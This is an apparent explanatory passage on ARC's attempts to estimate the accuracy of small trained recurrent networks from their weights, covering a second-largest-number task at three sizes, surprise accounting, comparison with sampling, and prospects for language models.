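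| hidden units | list length | parameters | accuracy | ARC's view of its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | incomplete |

ARC uses two tests of success. The first is to match sampling's accuracy using the same amount of computing. The second, which ARC generally considers harder, is full understanding, meaning that the explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network.

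The smallest network passes both. For two numbers, x0 and x1, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, whose two units end up with the values

ReLU(x1 - x0) and ReLU(x0 - x1)

The first minus the second is x1 - x0. If this is positive, x0 is smaller, and the network picks the first position. The trained network does almost the same thing, but in two of the six regions where it is linear, it weights the two numbers unequally by about one part in 2,048. This tilts its decision boundary slightly away from the line x0 = x1. The wedge between the boundary and this line contains about one input in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

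ARC's estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the other four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the last two. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training.

Going through the linear regions one at a time works less well for longer lists, because the number of regions can grow exponentially. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work, and its estimate roughly matched the result from sampling. The analysis also helped ARC build a network by hand with an accuracy of 99.99%.

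The network with 432 parameters has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for units with a recognisable function. One unit keeps a running maximum. If the maximum so far is M and the next number is x, another unit computes ReLU(x - M), which is how much the maximum rises. A third computes how far the newest number is below the maximum, and two more do the same with one earlier number left out of the maximum. Leaving numbers out helps to find the second-largest number, which is the smallest of the maximums obtained by leaving out each number in turn. For the list 3, 8, 5, these maximums are 8, 5 and 8, so the second-largest number is 5.

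That accounts for five of the sixteen units. Most of the others have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't found their roles. ARC used the idea to build a network with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The small approximation errors also grow as ARC analyzes more complicated units. Most importantly, ARC couldn't use its partial explanation to get a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

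ARC has made this network a public challenge. Entrants can rule out lucky guesses by adding noise to the weights and checking that their method matches sampling on average over many noisy copies. ARC says that success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be "a major research breakthrough".

An estimator may be useful before it passes either test. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the accuracy of a small recurrent network from its weights and trains the network to raise the estimate. Accuracy measured on a sample gives gradient descent no signal, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer unchanged. Developers therefore normally train on a smoother substitute called cross-entropy loss. Training on the estimates often gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy loss.

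### Computational hardness or missing technique?

The hardness theorems do not explain the failure at 432 parameters. They concern exact answers over infinite families of networks, whereas this challenge requires only matching the accuracy of sampling on one small network.

The network's accuracy is also easy to estimate by running it on many inputs. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a million runs take about three billion. An ordinary computer can do that in seconds, and the estimate is accurate to within about 0.02 percentage points. The max-of-four and shuffling networks are even easier, because a computer can try every input. ARC doesn't have a way to derive the accuracy from the weights with a similar amount of computation.

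This limit on computation makes the challenge harder than it sounds, because sampling works well on small networks. A thousand runs take about three million multiplications and give an estimate that is typically off by 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator has to match that accuracy with the same number of multiplications, which leaves little room for studying how sixteen units interact over ten steps. Each run has 160 ReLU evaluations, so going through every on/off pattern is infeasible, even though many of the 2^160 patterns can never occur.

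The exponential growth in regions is a computational obstacle only for methods that visit them one by one. ARC used symmetries to avoid part of this obstacle in the 32-parameter network, and nobody has proved that something similar is impossible for the larger one. The most natural reason that the larger network remains unexplained is therefore a missing technique. Alternatively, trained networks of this kind may have no explanation good enough to match sampling, which would make ARC's matching sampling principle false. Or a good π may exist but take too long to find. A few researchers failing to explain one network is weak evidence for either of the last two possibilities.

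### From toy networks to language models

The successes show that explaining how a trained network works can greatly reduce the computation needed to obtain a sound guarantee, even when nobody designed the network with proofs in mind. They don't show how often this will work, and the toy tasks were favourable because researchers could write down the correct answer to every input and already had some idea of which algorithms might produce it. Nobody has a comparable description of what a language model should do with arbitrary text.

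The proofs also take more computation as the vocabulary grows. The second method for the max-of-four transformer goes through combinations of three tokens. There are about 260,000 combinations with 64 numbers, but there would be about 10^14 with the 48,262 tokens in Wu and Hilton's small language models. A deeper network would also add leftover errors from more layers, and these errors already ruined some proofs for a single layer.

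ARC argues that fully explaining language models practically requires being able to explain AlgZoo networks, since language models can easily do the same tasks. This argument is convincing for complete explanations but less so for estimates of a single probability, because the estimator might be able to treat most of the network as noise. ARC also sees its unit-by-unit analysis as preparation for an algorithm that would find explanations automatically, and such an algorithm might succeed where people fail.

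Larger networks are not necessarily harder to estimate. ARC's estimator for random networks becomes more accurate as they get wider, because the effects of individual units average out. The 432-parameter network has only sixteen units, so little averages out and each unit can matter. A wide trained network might be easier to estimate because more averages out, or harder because training has created relationships among many units.
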